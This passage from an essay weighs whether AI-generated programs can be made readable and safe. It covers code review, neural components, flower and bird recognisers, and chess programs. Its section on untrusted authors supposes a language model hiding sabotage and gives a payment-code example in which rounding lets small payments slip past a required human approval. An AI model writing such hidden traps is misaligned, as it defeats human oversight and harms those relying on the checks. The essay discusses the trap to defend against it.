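A search that rewards only the score does not favor programs that keep this structure, and even with a size penalty it can produce short but confusing ones. Constructability relies on reviewers to reject confusing changes, and it is unclear how much they could review.

Recent evidence comes from much smaller programs than either proposal needs. The rock-paper-scissors program that Wang and colleagues evolved for GPT 5.1 in 2026 has only about 130 lines, and they interpreted it themselves. Pelleriti and colleagues left most of the labelling of edits to a language model. Neither study used a reviewer's approval to decide which programs survived.

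Much of the case for readability disappears if people stop reviewing code. *does code quality still matter* (2026), a programmer's blog post, argues that quality matters while people have to review and fix code, but leaves open whether it will matter once they don't. Readable code improves safety only if someone competent reads it or an automatic tool checks it, and otherwise may be as dangerous as a black box.

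### Code from an author that nobody trusts

Reviewers also have to consider that the language model might hide something. The Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent, shows that people can do this. Suppose that a program makes payments and must get a person's approval once the day's total exceeds 1,000:

```
total_today = total_today + round(amount / 100) * 100
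if total_today > 1000:
    ask_for_approval()
```

The first line appears to round each payment to the nearest hundred, perhaps to keep the records tidy. Payments of 500 and 600 correctly trigger the request for approval. But a payment of 49 rounds to 0, so the program could make a thousand of them, worth 49,000 in total, without requesting approval.

A reviewer cannot tell from these lines whether the author was careless or malicious, and the damage is the same either way. Guarding against hidden sabotage therefore requires guarding against nearly all serious bugs. An automatic check that "total_today" always equals the sum of the payments would catch this bug immediately, but somebody has to think of adding it.

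*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* acknowledges that the language model must be trustworthy enough not to hide such traps. It argues that this should be easier than making an independent AI agent safe, because writing a program is a limited task that does not require the model to have lasting goals of its own. That is plausible, but the post does not test it.

Ordinary GP avoids part of the problem because random mutation has no intentions, but selection can still produce the same trap. If the fitness score rewarded completed payments and penalised requests for approval, a mutation that introduced the rounding would score well and spread.

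### Readable code with neural parts

A compromise is to use neural networks only where plain code works badly, usually for perception, and to write the rest as a readable program. A driving program might contain these lines:

```
p = pedestrian_network(camera_image)     (a number from 0 to 1)
if p > 0.2:
    brake()
```

A reader can prove from this code that the car brakes whenever the network's output is above 0.2, but not that it brakes whenever there is a pedestrian, because what the network detects remains opaque. If the network outputs 0.1 for someone in an unusual costume, the readable part works exactly as written and the car does not brake.

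Dividing perception into smaller networks makes some of it easier to check. Supporters of constructability tried this with photographs of flowers. They trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise the central disk, then combined them to recognise flower heads with 85% accuracy. On a set where guessing would be right half the time, their complete flower detector was right less than 80% of the time, while an ordinary network was right 92% of the time. A commenter questioned whether the write-up gave the sizes of the networks correctly, so the comparison is only a rough indication of how much accuracy is lost by dividing the task.

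A readable program lets a developer see which part failed. If the program misses a flower, the developer might find that the petal network gave a low value while the disk network gave a high one. But people chose the label "petal", and the network may actually respond to bright colours. The developer can check this by testing it on bright objects that aren't flowers.

Rudin describes a different combination for recognising birds. A network compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head or throat of a known species, and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes researchers derived them from. The user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network still calculates the similarities, so the user may not know why it scored two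 throats as similar.

Chess programs can rely on opaque networks to different degrees. A single network could choose every move. A more readable program would search through possible moves with ordinary code and use a network only to score the resulting positions. A still more readable one would replace the network with a weighted sum of named features, such as whether the king has three pawns in front of it. In the second program, a reader can follow the search but not why the network scores one position above another, and much of the program's playing strength comes from those scores.

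The proportion of readable code is therefore a poor measure of how much of a system people understand. If a program has a thousand clear lines and one call to a network, and those lines only prepare the network's input and act on its output, every important decision may still be opaque.
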